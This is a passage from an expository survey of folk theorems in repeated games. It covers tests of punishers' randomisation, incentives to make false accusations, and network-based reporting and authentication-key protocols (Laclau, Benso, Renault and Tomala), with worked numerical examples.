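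The paper's folk theorem covers all feasible payoffs above the weaker minmax level, provided that the set of these payoffs has full dimension. In its proof, the players ignore which permitted action a punisher chose, so the objection does not affect the bonus itself. The objection does affect payoffs between the two minmax levels, which the theorem does not cover. In the warehouse game, these are the deviator's payoffs between 0 and 1.

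### Testing whether punishers randomised

The players could check afterwards whether punishers randomised properly, instead of making them indifferent. One raid can't show this, but a hundred near raids in a row would be hard to explain as chance. Gossner (1995), in *The Folk Theorem for Finitely Repeated Games with Mixed Strategies*, uses such a test for games of known length without discounting. In an earlier theorem by Benoit and Krishna, the game ends with a stretch of stage-game equilibria that can reward or punish each player. Gossner extends that theorem to punishments that require unobserved randomisation.

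Gossner's test groups the periods by the combination of actions the other players took. About half of the punisher's raids should have been near ones when the goods were in the far warehouse, and likewise when they were in the near warehouse. Checking only her total number of near raids would not be enough, because she could alternate between near and far, which gives the right total but lets the deviator dodge every raid. For each group, the test compares the number of times she took each action with the number expected from the prescribed probabilities. It then adds up the differences and divides by the total number of periods. The punisher passes if the result is below a small threshold.

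Suppose a punisher alternates between near and far raids for 100 periods and the deviator always dodges. The goods are in the far warehouse in 50 periods, and the punisher raids the near one in all 50, when the expected number is 25. The opposite happens in the other 50 periods. The four differences of 25 add up to 100, so the score is 1. A punisher who randomised properly would score close to 0.

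Gossner proves that if the punishment is long enough, a punisher who randomises as prescribed will almost certainly pass the test, whatever the others do. He also proves that if all the punishers pass, the deviator's average payoff during the punishment can't be much above her minmax level. So the others don't need to know how a punisher made her choices, only that the choices were random enough to hold the deviator's payoff down.

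Only punishers who pass get a reward at the end of the game. The reward has to be very large, because a punisher could gain in every period of the punishment by not randomising properly, while proper randomisation may improve her chance of passing only a little. Let C be the size of the largest payoff in the game, P the length of the punishment, and q the highest chance that a punisher who randomises properly will fail. Gossner's proof requires a total reward of more than 2CP/q, apart from a small allowance for rewards that the players cannot set exactly. With C = 3, P = 100 and q = 0.01, this threshold is 60,000. The final stretch must be long enough to provide this reward, but it hardly affects average payoffs if the whole game is long enough.

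A punisher can still exploit the tolerance of the test. Suppose a simplified test allows her up to 60 near raids in 100. If she randomises properly, she will exceed 60 less than 2 per cent of the time. But she could aim for 60 and save 20 in total, and a deviator who expected this would get about 0.2 a period instead of 0. Gossner does not specify what punishers do in each period. The proof shows only that a punisher would never choose a strategy that fails the test too often.

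The correction term works even for a one-period punishment, and with it a punisher never loses her reward through bad luck. The test needs long punishments, but its rewards only need to be large enough, not exact. Proposition 1 would still apply to the test in a game with discounting, because how punishers used the tolerance would depend on δ. But the deviator's payoff would stay close to her minmax level for a range of discount factors, since the punishers would want to pass the test at all of them.

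Testing raises a further difficulty in an open-ended game. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) examines it for players who should randomise on the agreed path, and who switch permanently to punishment if a test finds enough evidence that someone has not randomised as prescribed. One version tests continuously and limits the chance that the players will ever punish someone who complied. But it deters only deviations that use the same wrong probabilities in every period, and its Nash equilibrium need not be subgame perfect. The other version tests each block of periods separately. It deters all kinds of deviation and is subgame perfect, in a relaxed sense that disregards very unlikely histories, but it does not limit the overall chance of a false alarm. If each block has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, players who all comply have a 63 per cent chance of starting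 a permanent punishment within 100 blocks.

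## Public reports and the temptation to accuse falsely

Players can start a punishment only once they know whom to punish. They know this if everyone sees every action, but often only some players notice a deviation. The others must then rely on *reports*, which are messages about what a player did or saw that don't directly affect payoffs. The bonus makes reports hard to trust, because a player can earn it by getting someone else punished.

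### Why a believed accusation pays

Suppose that in the three-player game each player sees only how the others treat her. If player 2 harms player 1, player 1 loses 2 and player 3 sees nothing. Player 3 will join in punishing player 2 only if player 1 reports the harm, and player 1 can report it whether or not it happened.

Suppose also that player 3 believes every report. Player 1 is in her own reward phase, where she helps in every period and gets 3. If she accuses player 2, she and player 3 harm player 2 for T periods, and player 2 then becomes the helper. From the start of that punishment, player 1 can expect a punisher's usual average of 7δ^T − 2, which is more than 3 if δ^T is above 5/7. With T = 1 and δ = 0.9, lying gives her an average of 4.3. The punishers are willing to punish only if δ is at least 2/3, so with T = 1 the strategies can both sustain punishment and deter this lie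 only if δ is between 2/3 and 5/7.

In general, a false accusation pays if

(1−δ^T)w + δ^T(v′+ρ) > v′

As δ approaches 1 with T fixed, the left side approaches v′ + ρ, so the lie pays for any positive ρ.

A bonus chosen to fit δ can motivate punishers without tempting player 1 to lie, provided she has done nothing wrong herself. At δ = 0.9 and T = 1, punishers need a bonus of at least 0.37, and player 1 gains by lying only if the bonus is above 0.56, so a bonus of 0.45 would meet both conditions.

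If she has just cheated, she compares the payoff from lying with the payoff from being punished, which is only 3δ^T. Blaming player 2 is better if ρδ^T is greater than 2(1−δ^T), which at δ = 0.9 means any bonus above 0.22. In this game, every bonus large enough to make punishers comply also leads a guilty player to blame someone else, because punishers comply only if they would rather punish than become the next target, and a guilty player who can shift the blame has almost the same choice.

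Player 3 may have the opposite temptation. Suppose player 2 harms her while player 1 is helping, and nobody else notices. If she reports it, she gets −2 for T periods before returning to 5 a period, whereas she keeps her 5 throughout if she says nothing. The bonus cannot stop player 1 from reporting harm that never happened or player 3 from hiding harm that did, so the rules for believing reports have to prevent both.

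### Two witnesses for every player

One such rule is to compare reports. In Ben-Porath and Kahneman (1996), *Communication in repeated games with private monitoring*, each player sees the actions of only some of the others and can make public announcements about the players she sees. If at least two others observe each player, patient players can sustain the same payoffs as in the folk theorem for games where everyone sees every action. The result uses *sequential equilibrium*, which adapts subgame perfection to games in which players know different things. Each player's strategy must be optimal given beliefs that fit what she has observed.

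According to Aoyagi (2005), in *Collusion through Mediated Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, if two witnesses give incompatible reports about a player, the others punish the witnesses. A witness who considers making a false accusation expects the other witness to tell the truth, so she expects to be contradicted and punished, not to receive a bonus. Hiding a real deviation leads to the same result.

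The honest witness suffers too, because a contradiction shows that someone lied but not who. She could avoid this only by telling the same lie, but she has no reason to expect the other witness to lie. Two witnesses who agreed on a lie in advance could frame anyone, but equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by deviating alone. The rule also requires both witnesses to see the action without error, so it can fail when signals are random.

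A single witness's report cannot be checked against another. Laclau (2013), in *Repeated games with local monitoring and private communication*, reaches a similar condition for players who see their neighbours' actions and send one another private messages: the folk theorem holds if and only if each player has two neighbours. Ben-Porath and Kahneman also found that one observer per player is enough for cooperation if players are infinitely patient, caring only about their long-run average payoffs.

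In the three-player game, two players cannot both be held to 0 at the same time, because that would take four acts of harm per period and three players can commit only three. Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2002), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring*, explain that if the same pair keeps contradicting each other, the others will eventually be unable to lower both payoffs any further. They solve this by changing who watches whom after each contradiction. A new contradiction then involves a different pair, so the players never have to punish the same pair twice in a row.

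In that paper, looking at another player's action lowers the observer's payoff, and only one player watches each player at a time. The second report comes from the player being watched. Time is divided into segments of K periods. In outline, the monitor secretly picks one period in which to look, and the player secretly picks one in which to depart from the usual action. At the end of the segment, they simultaneously announce what they did and saw. If the monitor guessed instead of looking, or the player departed more often than she should, the announcements will conflict with probability at least 1/K. With K = 10, the punishment must therefore lower the cheater's payoff by more than ten times what she gained.

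### Noticing a deviation without knowing whose it was

Witnesses in these models know whom they saw deviate. In Laclau's network model from the previous section, by contrast, a player sees only her own payoff. A deviation changes the payoffs of all the deviator's neighbours, so they notice that something is wrong. But a player with several neighbours may be unable to tell which of them deviated.

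If player i suspects either j or k, a fourth player who is a neighbour of j but not of k can help identify the deviator. It is j if the fourth player's payoff also changed, and k otherwise. Such a player exists unless j and k have the same neighbours, apart from each other.

Laclau's theorem shows that if no two players have the same neighbours, not counting each other, patient players can sustain every feasible payoff vector above the minmax levels. This holds in every game on that network where payoffs respond to each neighbour and the payoff set has full dimension. If two players do have the same neighbours, the folk theorem fails in at least one such game. Laclau constructs a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which, like sequential equilibrium, requires each strategy to be optimal given beliefs that fit the player's observations. The exact beliefs hardly matter here, because a player's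 strategy is optimal as long as she doesn't suspect simultaneous deviations by several players when her observations have a simpler explanation.

More links do not always help, because in a complete network, where all players are neighbours, every player notices each deviation and suspects all the others. A circle of five or more players meets the condition, but a circle of four does not, because players at opposite corners share both neighbours. A tree, a network without circles, meets it only if any two end points are at least three links apart. Laclau applies this to a team whose members are paid according to the efforts of their direct colleagues. If two assistants work only with the same manager, the manager can see that one of them has slacked, but nobody can confirm which.

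The version Laclau published in 2014 adds a result for networks that fail the condition. The folk theorem holds on any network if the payoffs allow the players to tell deviators apart, in a sense the paper calls Joint Pairwise Identifiability.

### When nobody can tell two suspects apart

To prove that the condition is necessary, Laclau constructs a game around players j and k, who have the same neighbours, and one of those neighbours, i. Each chooses C or D. Player i gets 1 if j and k make the same choice and 0 otherwise. Leaving out some very small terms that make every payoff respond to every neighbour, j and k get:

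| | i chooses C | i chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| j gets, if she chooses C | 0 | 2 |
| j gets, if she chooses D | 0 | 6 |
| k gets, if she chooses C | 2 | 0 |
| k gets, if she chooses D | 6 | 0 |

If j and k always choose C, and i chooses C half the time, all three average 1. But j and k would each prefer D. Player i cannot punish both, because choosing C holds j to 0 but lets k earn up to 6, while choosing D holds k to 0 but lets j earn up to 6.

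Suppose j deviates by tossing a coin to choose between C and D in every period, and sends the messages she would have sent if k had deviated this way. Player i then gets 1 or 0 with equal probability. If k does the same and blames j, player i sees the same pattern of payoffs and messages. No one else can help player i tell which of them deviated, because every other player is a neighbour of both j and k or of neither.

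Player i must therefore respond in the same way to both deviations. Let b be the discounted share of periods in which i chooses C. If j deviates by tossing coins, j gets an average of 4 whenever i chooses D, for an overall payoff of 4(1−b). If k does so instead, k's payoff is 4b. These payoffs add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more, while each player gets 1 by complying. This holds at every δ below 1, so the payoffs (1, 1, 1) are not even a Nash equilibrium outcome.

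A very small change can restore the folk theorem. In a related example, Laclau gives one of the two suspects another neighbour, whose payoff changes by ε if that suspect deviates. However small ε is, this neighbour can tell the other players which suspect deviated.

The counterexample also depends on i needing opposite actions to punish j and k. If one response punishes whoever deviated, the players may not need to know who it was. Yoon (1999), in *A Folk Theorem under Anonymity*, studies symmetric games in which everyone sees which actions the players took but not who took them. Each player still knows whether she deviated. In the punishment phase, the innocent players all choose the same punishing action, and the deviator is supposed to choose a different one. If she chooses the punishing action instead, one entry in the list of actions is wrong and the punishment starts again. The same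 method works in the reward phase, where everyone except the deviator gets a bonus. Players cannot frame each other under these strategies because they make no reports about each other.

### Announcing who is innocent

When the players do need a name, Laclau has them announce who is innocent instead of whom they suspect. In every period, each player publicly names a set of players whom she clears of having deviated in the previous period. Her announcement depends on what happened to her:

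- If she noticed nothing and did nothing wrong, she names herself and her neighbours.
- If her payoff showed a deviation, she names everyone except her neighbours.
- If she deviated herself, she names everyone except herself, which amounts to a confession.

The others ignore private messages and announcements that take any other form. A player is clear if at least two players name her; otherwise she is a suspect.

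Laclau works through an example with four players in a line, 1–2–3–4, where each player's neighbours are the players next to them. The table gives the announcements in several situations, including some in which a player lies.

| What happened | 1 names | 2 names | 3 names | 4 names | Named fewer than twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody deviated | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 | nobody |
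| 2 deviated | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 3 | 3, 4 | 2 |
| 2 deviated, and 3 pretends not to have noticed | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 2 |
| Nobody deviated, but 1 claims that 2 did | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 | nobody |
| 1 deviated | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 1 |
| Nobody deviated, but 2 claims to have noticed something | 1, 2 | 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 1 |

In the fourth row, player 1 tries to frame player 2 and fails, because player 2 and player 3 both name player 2 as innocent. Everyone can see that player 1 lied, but the others don't punish her. Messages don't directly affect payoffs, so she gains nothing from a lie that changes nobody's later actions.

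The third row shows why deviators have to confess. Player 3 saw player 2 deviate and covers for her by naming her. If player 2 also named herself, she would have two mentions and go free, but she confesses and so has only one. Although player 2 broke the rules earlier, an equilibrium only has to deal with one player breaking them at a time. When player 3 lies, player 2 is therefore assumed to be following her strategy again, which tells her to confess. Player 3 gains nothing by lying, because the lie doesn't avoid the loss from punishing her.

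Player 2 has a slight reason not to confess. Silence never hurts her, since honest witnesses would expose her anyway, and it saves her if player 3 lies to cover for her. Confession is therefore *weakly dominated*. It is still part of an equilibrium, because a player who expects the others to be honest gains nothing from silence.

Laclau sketches a scheme that makes confession strictly better by giving a deviator who confesses a bonus of ρ/2 in the reward phase. The bonus has to be less than ρ, or punishers might prefer to refuse to punish and then confess. The same calculation that made false accusations attractive applies to this smaller bonus. With v′ = 3 and ρ = 2, a player who is getting 3 could deviate, confess, get 0 for T periods and then get 4 for ever. To prevent this, δ^T has to be below 3/4, so the punishment can't be short if players are patient.

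### A witness whom nobody can check

Player 1 ends up under suspicion in both of the last two rows of the table, although she is guilty in only one of them. Player 2 is her only neighbour, so nobody else can check what player 2 says about her. Confession helps if player 1 deviates and player 2 covers for her, because she then has only player 2's mention. It doesn't help if player 2 accuses her falsely.

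Player 1 will deny the charge, but she might also deny a true one. If she had deviated and refused to confess, the announcements would be the same as those in the last row, so players 3 and 4 cannot tell whether player 1 deviated or player 2 lied. Player 2 could collect the bonus by framing player 1 if they always believed her, and player 1 could deviate without being punished if they never did.

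Laclau's solution is to punish both. In general, let k be a player whose only neighbour is l. Whenever the count leaves k or l under suspicion, the others treat both as deviators. This is feasible because no player is a neighbour of both, so nobody has to carry out two punishments at once. Player l minmaxes k, while k and l's other neighbours minmax l. In the line, player 2 punishes player 1, and players 1 and 3 punish player 2. Player 4, who affects neither of them, may take any action as long as she announces it.

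The joint punishment applies even in the second row, where everyone knows that player 2 is the deviator. If the others sometimes punished her alone and sometimes together with player 1, she could get the punishment she preferred by choosing how to deviate. Player 1 may therefore be punished even when everyone knows that she did not deviate.

The reward phase has to change as well, though only after a joint punishment. Player k then gets no bonus, player l gets ρ/2, and all the others get ρ, including those who took no part in punishing. With v′ = 3 for everyone and ρ = 2, the rewards in the four-player line would be:

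| Pair punished | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

If player 2 falsely accuses player 1, player 2 goes through T periods of punishment and then gets 4, her lowest payoff in any reward phase. If she was already getting 4, she goes through the punishment only to return to the same payoff. On the agreed path she must get more than 4, which Laclau can ensure by choosing a small ρ. Player 1 can also trigger the joint punishment by falsely confessing, but afterwards she gets 3, her own lowest reward-phase payoff.

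Players 3 and 4 would gain from the punishment of players 1 and 2, but neither can cause it. Players 1 and 2 each have two mentions without any help from player 4, and if player 3 stayed silent about player 2, player 2 would still have two, from player 1 and herself. No player on the network can get others punished by a single false message without being punished too, so a liar can't obtain the gain of ρ that made lying attractive, even though that gain still exists.

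Laclau later omits the ρ/2 when writing out the exact payoffs, which include the correction for what each punisher received, and in the proof neither k nor l gets a bonus. With or without the ρ/2, l is worse off than after anyone else's punishment. During the joint punishment, k and l are willing to minmax each other even without a full bonus because, as in a two-player game, refusing would only prolong their own punishment.

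These rewards work only if the players can keep two people's payoffs below the rest at the same time, and by different amounts. Non-equivalent utilities do not guarantee this, so Laclau assumes full dimensionality.

### Punishment that starts late

Reporting also delays punishment. A deviation in period t changes the neighbours' payoffs at the end of that period. The neighbours announce the deviation in period t+1, while everyone is still playing the planned actions, and the punishment starts in period t+2. The deviator can therefore deviate again in period t+1.

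Laclau therefore adapts the three conditions from Fudenberg and Maskin's 1991 paper. As before, M is the greatest payoff a player can get in one period, and ε is how far her continuation payoff may fall short of its target. The punishment length T must satisfy

(1) (1−δ²)M + δ^(T+3)v′ < v′ − ε

(2) (1−δ²)M + δ^(T+3)v′ < (1−δ^(T+2))w + δ^(T+2)(v′+ρ)

(3) (1−δ²)M + δ^(T+3)v′ < (1−δ²)w + δ²(v′+ρ)

On the left side, the deviator gets M for two periods instead of one. Otherwise the three conditions deter the same deviations as in the 1991 paper. The right side of (2) is conservative, since it has a punisher receiving w for two more periods than the punishment lasts.

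The exponent T + 3 is one more than the sum of the two periods of deviation and the T periods of punishment. Laclau's text gives two dates, one period apart, for the start of the reward phase. The effect of this discrepancy disappears as δ approaches 1.

The delay matters more when players are less patient. With the payoffs used earlier to illustrate the 1991 conditions (M = 6, w = −2, v′ = 3, ρ = 2 and ε = 0.3), a three-period punishment satisfied those conditions at δ = 0.9 when everyone saw every action. With Laclau's delay, condition (1) requires at least four periods. But at T = 4 the left side of condition (2) is 2.57 and the right side is 1.72, and longer punishments widen the gap, so no punishment length satisfies both conditions at δ = 0.9.

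At δ = 0.99, twelve periods are enough, the same number as without the delay. Two periods at M matter little to such patient players, and the delay also postpones the deviator's return to v′. As δ approaches 1, the terms for the two periods vanish, and Laclau can choose T as Fudenberg and Maskin do.

### Why the announcements must be public

If player 1 could tell player 3 that she had deviated and tell player 4 that she had not, player 3 might start a punishment while player 4 stayed on the agreed path. Laclau avoids this by letting players make announcements that everyone knows everyone has received, like an email with all recipients listed. The strategies need such announcements both when a player has a single neighbour, since one message can then determine whether a punishment takes place, and in the punishment phase, when players announce their randomised actions.

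Private messages are enough if every player has at least two neighbours and the minmax levels are those that punishers can enforce without randomising. Laclau finds that, without discounting, they are enough on every network that meets the condition on neighbours. Even then, players can write to anyone on the network. Benso contrasts this global communication, which Ben-Porath and Kahneman also assume, with models in which a player can talk only to her neighbours and relies on them to pass messages on.

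## Passing the accusation through a network

When players observe and write to only their neighbours, a player who is supposed to pass on an accusation may suppress it or change the name in it, and a player who wants a bonus may invent one.

Suppose players 1, 2, 3 and 4 form a circle in that order. If player 1 cheats, players 2 and 4 see it and know who did it. Player 3 sees nothing, but the others may need her help to hold player 1 to a payoff of 0. If player 2 accuses player 1 and player 4 denies it, player 3 has to work out which of them is lying.

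### Networks without a bottleneck

A network is *2-connected* if removing any one player leaves the rest connected. A circle has this property, but a line does not, because removing an inner player cuts it in two. Hassler Whitney proved that a network of three or more players is 2-connected exactly when any two players lie on a common cycle, a closed route that visits nobody twice. News about a deviator can then reach any other player by two routes that share no intermediate player.

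Renault and Tomala (1998), in *Repeated proximity games*, proved that a folk theorem holds for every payoff function if and only if the network is 2-connected. Three players in a line, 1–2–3, form a network that is not 2-connected, and player 3 knows only what player 2 tells her about player 1. Player 2 can keep quiet if player 1 cheats. He can also accuse player 1 falsely by working out what he would have written had player 1 cheated and sending that, so player 3 cannot tell a forged accusation from a real one.

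As in the previous section, nobody can check what the witness says. Laclau could solve that problem there by punishing both suspects, because no player had to punish both at once. Here everyone's payoff may depend on everyone's actions, and player 3 may need to take one action to punish player 1 and the opposite action to punish player 2.

This condition, 2-connectedness, neither implies nor follows from the one for players who see only their own payoffs. A circle of four players is 2-connected but fails the earlier condition, while a line of four meets the earlier condition but is not 2-connected. In the earlier case players had to identify the deviator, whereas here her neighbours know who she is and have to get her name to the others.

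Nava (2015) explains in *Repeated Games and Networks* that Renault and Tomala's model has no discounting and requires only Nash equilibrium. Players can therefore spend any finite number of periods signalling through their actions without affecting their long-run payoffs, and punishers need not be willing to punish. Subgame perfection and related concepts are stricter, because the strategies must also remain optimal after histories in which a different player lied in each period.

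A majority vote does not solve this problem. *Robust Communication on Networks* (Laclau, Renou and Venel, 2020) shows this with a message that travels by three separate routes, each with two intermediaries. Suppose the message is A. The first intermediary on route 1 changes it to B, and a period later the second intermediary on route 2 changes her copy to C. The receiver gets B, C and A. She would have got the same messages if the original had been B, the first intermediary on route 3 had changed it to A, and the second on route 2 had changed it to C. With five routes a majority would be enough, but a 2-connected network guarantees only two.

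### Keys, blocks and the rule for belief

Benso sets out to prove the folk theorem for all 2-connected networks with discounting, using perfect Bayesian equilibrium and assuming full dimensionality. The strategies have four phases:

1. *Agreed path.* Players follow a fixed sequence of actions that gives each her agreed payoff. In every period each player also sends her neighbours an empty message with a random number between 0 and 1, her *authentication key* for that period.
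2. *Communication phase.* After a deviation in period t₀, the news spreads for L periods. Meanwhile everyone keeps playing the actions of the phase they were in.
3. *Punishment phase.* From period t₀ + L + 1, the others minmax the deviator for T periods.
4. *Reward phase.* Once records of the punishers' actions have circulated for L periods, everyone but the deviator gets the bonus ρ, with the usual correction.

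The keys let players prove that someone lied. In the circle of four, player 2's key goes to players 1 and 3. If player 4 can tell player 3 what that key was, she must have got it from player 1, since the chance of guessing it is zero. Quoting the key therefore shows player 3 that player 1, the other neighbour of player 2, disputes what player 2 said.

During the communication phase, a player who knows of the deviation repeats the deviator's name and the date in every period, with a new key each time. She also sends a number about each neighbour. If she caught the neighbour lying, the number is the neighbour's true key from the period of the lie. Otherwise it is random. Players pass on the numbers they receive about people who are not their neighbours, and anyone who fails to pass one on must do so in the next period.

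Let n′ be the length of the longest cycle in the network. Benso divides the communication phase into n′ − 3 blocks of 2n′ − 3 periods each. At the end of a block, a player who has not yet learned of the deviation believes a neighbour's report if it passes two tests:

- The neighbour sent the same report in at least n′ − 1 periods of the block.
- By the last of those periods, no other neighbour had quoted the sender's true key from the first of them.

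In the circle of four, a block has five periods, and a report must appear in three of them to be believable. Players far from the deviator don't know when the first block began, but they learn this from the date in the report.

### Why lies fail and the truth gets through

Benso's Lemma 1 states that nobody learns a false accusation, provided at most one player departs from the strategies in any period. Suppose player 2 falsely accuses player 1 in the first three periods of a block. Since player 2 is the one lying, everyone else is honest in those periods. Player 1 releases player 2's first key in the second period, player 4 passes it on in the third, and player 3 rejects the accusation. On a longer cycle the key passes through at most n′ − 2 players, so it still arrives by the last of the n′ − 1 periods. Under Benso's instructions, players who are neighbours of both accuser and accused expose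 a false accuser. A circle of four or more has no such players, so the accused must do it herself.

Lemma 2 states that at least one more player learns the truth in each block. The news travels both ways around a cycle from the deviator. Let p be the last player to have learned it in one direction and q the last in the other. The next player after p fails to learn the news only if p leaves it out too often, or if the player behind p falsely discredits her by releasing her keys. Each period p spends lying removes one of the runs of n′ − 1 honest reports that she could have completed, and the player behind her must spend a period discrediting each remaining run. Together they need at least n′ − 1 lies. Stopping the news on q's side takes another n′ − 1, so stopping it in both directions takes at least 2n′ − 2. With one liar per period, a block can contain only 2n′ − 3 lies, which is too few.

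This count assumes that the four possible liars are different people, which fails in the first block because the deviator is the player behind both p and q. As printed, the rules let her silence both neighbours at once. In the circle of four, player 1 can release the previous period's keys of both player 2 and player 4 in the second, third and fourth periods of the block. Each of them passes the other's keys on to player 3, who then rejects ten honest reports and has learned nothing when the only block ends.

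Laclau and colleagues, whose protocol Benso adapts, have a rule for when the original sender claims that both her neighbours lied in the same period. The neighbours know that she is lying, since only one player lies at a time, so they pass on a random number instead of the key. The sender must make such claims to both neighbours together, so that each sees what the other was told. Benso's protocol needs a similar rule, which is enough to restore Lemma 2 in the circle of four.

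### How the delay affects incentives

After a deviation, the players must wait until everyone is sure to know. This takes

L = 1 + (n′ − 3)(2n′ − 3)

periods, or 6, 15 and 28 for circles of four, five and six players. For a circle of ten it is 120. The delay depends on the longest cycle, not on how far the news has to travel. If six players are all neighbours of one another, everybody sees every deviation at once, but the formula still gives 28.

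The deviator benefits from the delay. She gets d in the period when she cheats, her agreed payoff v for L more periods, then 0 for T periods, and v′ from then on. Her total payoff is

d + v(δ + … + δ^L) + δ^(L+T+1)v′/(1−δ)

She loses as much from the punishment as before, but it starts L periods later, so her loss is discounted by a further factor of δ^L. With L fixed, this factor approaches 1 as δ approaches 1, so Benso can use Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 rule, M/v′ < 1 + T.

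A punisher who refuses once gains d − w in that period. While the report travels she gets what she would have got anyway. Only after L periods does she lose the bonus and go through her own punishment. If the punishment she refused to carry out would have ended by then, she complies if

d − w ≤ δ^(L+1)[ρ + (1−δ^T)v′]/(1−δ)

The right side grows without bound as δ approaches 1, because delaying a permanent bonus by L periods removes only a finite amount of its value.

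At a given δ, however, the delay matters a great deal. The table illustrates this with the payoffs of the three-player game (d = 4, w = −2, v′ = 3, ρ = 2 and T = 1). It leaves out the time needed to circulate records. The helper gets 3 and could get 4 by idling once.

| Longest cycle | Delay L | Helper complies if δ is at least | Punisher complies if δ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
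| 4 | 6 | 0.855 | 0.860 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.934 | 0.913 |
| 6 | 28 | 0.963 | 0.940 |

With longer delays the helper becomes harder to deter than the punisher, because she has no bonus to lose and one distant period at 0 is a weak threat. Kinateder (2006) found a similar pattern in *Repeated Games Played in a Network*, where news is slow but always truthful. The folk theorem still holds there, but the players may have fewer equilibria for a range of discount factors below 1.

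### Cheating again before the news arrives

The table assumes that a player cheats only once. But she has L periods before her punishment starts, and Benso's proof does not cover whether she would cheat again in that time. The paper allows several reports to travel at once but does not specify how to combine the resulting punishments.

If the players apply the printed dates to each offence separately, a deviation in period t₀ is punished from t₀ + L + 1 to t₀ + L + T, and another in period t₀ + 1 is punished from t₀ + L + 2 to t₀ + L + T + 1. The two punishments overlap in all but one period, so the second offence adds just one more period at 0 for the deviator.

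This can be too little. Suppose a player in a circle of four is getting v′ = 1 after an earlier punishment and could get 6 in any period by deviating. The rule M/v′ < 1 + T is satisfied by T = 6. With a δ close to 1, total payoffs are a good guide:

| What she does | Her total payoff | Total if she had complied for as long |
|---|---|---|
| Deviates once | 6 + 6 × 1 + 0 = 12 | 13 |
| Deviates in all 7 periods before punishment starts | 7 × 6 + 0 = 42 | 19 |

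In the second case the overlapping punishments last only 12 periods. A single deviation doesn't pay, but seven in a row do.

When news of a deviation spreads with a delay, the deviator can go on exploiting players who have not yet heard about her. This problem hardly arises when everyone sees every action, because punishment then starts in the next period and a player who is being minmaxed cannot gain by deviating again.

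One remedy is to add up the punishments, so that the deviator serves T periods for each offence, one after another. All players can count the offences because the reports contain dates. Seven deviations then lead to 42 periods at 0, and the deviator gets 42 in total, whereas she would have got 49 by complying.

T may also have to be longer to deter punishers from refusing repeatedly. A punisher who has refused once has already lost her bonus, so only the extra punishment can stop her from refusing again. At high δ, this requires Tv′ to exceed d − w. With w = −2 in the last example, T must be at least 9. Since neither T nor L has to grow with δ, the permanent bonus still deters the first refusal if players are patient enough.

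In the model from the previous section, where reporting takes one period, Laclau assumes that the deviator gets her greatest possible payoff in both the period of the offence and the next. Assuming the same for all L + 1 periods would require T = 30 in the example if the punishments still overlapped. The whole series of deviations would then be unprofitable, but a player who had cheated once would still want to continue. The strategies would have to prescribe that she continue, because in equilibrium she cannot gain by departing from them.

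### Earlier protocols for four players and for one message

Laclau (2012), in *Local Communication in Repeated Games with Local Monitoring*, had already proved the result for four players, under the stricter assumption that a player must send the same message to all her neighbours. In the circle of four, her protocol takes five rounds. Suppose player 1 cheats and player 2 denies it in round 1. In round 2, player 1 has to pass player 2's key to player 4. Player 4 quotes the key to player 3 in round 3, and player 3 then believes player 4.

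The deviator helps to convict herself. If she refuses in round 2, she is that round's only liar, and player 3 hears the truth from both neighbours. If player 4 fails to quote the key in round 3, player 1 releases player 4's key in round 4, and player 2 quotes it in round 5. Player 3 then relies on what player 2 said in round 3, because player 4 was the liar in that round.

Keys stop working if players 2 and 4 are also neighbours, because player 4 then hears player 2's key directly and can quote it whether or not player 2 lied. Laclau instead has the players compare reports, as Ben-Porath and Kahneman do. Everyone hears both reports, so the players can slightly lower the later payoffs of both 2 and 4 if the reports conflict. But player 2 might provoke a conflict to escape a punishment she is already undergoing, in which case the players restart that punishment.

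Benso's players can write to any subset of their neighbours, so another solution is for a player to use a separate key for each pair of neighbours and keep it from the others. Laclau and colleagues do this by sending keys only to the two neighbours on the chosen circle. But Benso describes one key per player and period, and if the neighbours share that key, player 4 could still discredit player 2.

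Laclau also covered some denser networks. If seven or more players sit in a ring and each is linked to the three nearest on either side, they need no keys. A player believes a name as soon as two neighbours report it in the same period, since they cannot both be lying. But Laclau left open the case of five players in a circle. In that circle, player 3's neighbours are players 2 and 4, and player 1's are players 2 and 5. If player 4 passes on player 2's key, player 3 cannot tell whether player 2 lied about player 1 or player 1 released the key without cause. Player 3 can learn what player 5 said only through player 4. The repeated reports in Benso's blocks are meant to settle such cases.

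The repetition comes from Laclau and colleagues, who study a single message from a sender to a distant receiver. They show that two separate routes are enough to deliver the message correctly, whatever the intermediaries want and even if a different one lies in each round. No one needs to punish the liars, because no single liar can change what the receiver learns. Intermediaries therefore gain nothing by lying and are willing to follow the protocol.

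Their formula for the number of rounds is Benso's with n′ replaced by the number of players on the two shortest separate routes, including the sender and the receiver. Benso needs the longest cycle because the news must reach everyone before a common starting date. Their players also know when the message is sent, while Benso's players have to infer it from the report.

The protocol relies on group messages that all recipients know they share. Laclau and colleagues note that purely private messages can fail even with two separate routes, and so can messages that always go to all neighbours. They suggest that in an organisation the key could be something only those at a meeting would know, such as the colour of the chair's tie. Even a small network needs many meetings, and their example with 28 rounds takes more than a hundred of them.

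### More than one liar at a time

All these protocols allow the liar to change from one period to the next, but two liars in the same period could defeat them. In the circle of four, players 2 and 4 could agree to accuse player 1 falsely, and player 3 would have no honest neighbour to contradict them.

Benso conjectures that a modified protocol could handle k simultaneous deviators if the network were 2k-connected, so that any two players lay on k cycles that share no other player. For two deviators, this means four separate routes between any two players. That requires at least five players, and if there are exactly five, each must be linked to all the others. Two players in a network of n have at most n − 1 separate routes between them, so the condition cannot be met if half or more of the players may lie at once.

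The conjecture concerns several players who deviate in the same period. If they also plan their lies together, the appropriate definition of equilibrium is unclear. Benso suggests allowing coalitions of a player's neighbours, and leaves open whether the members would share what they know.

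## When players see only noisy signals

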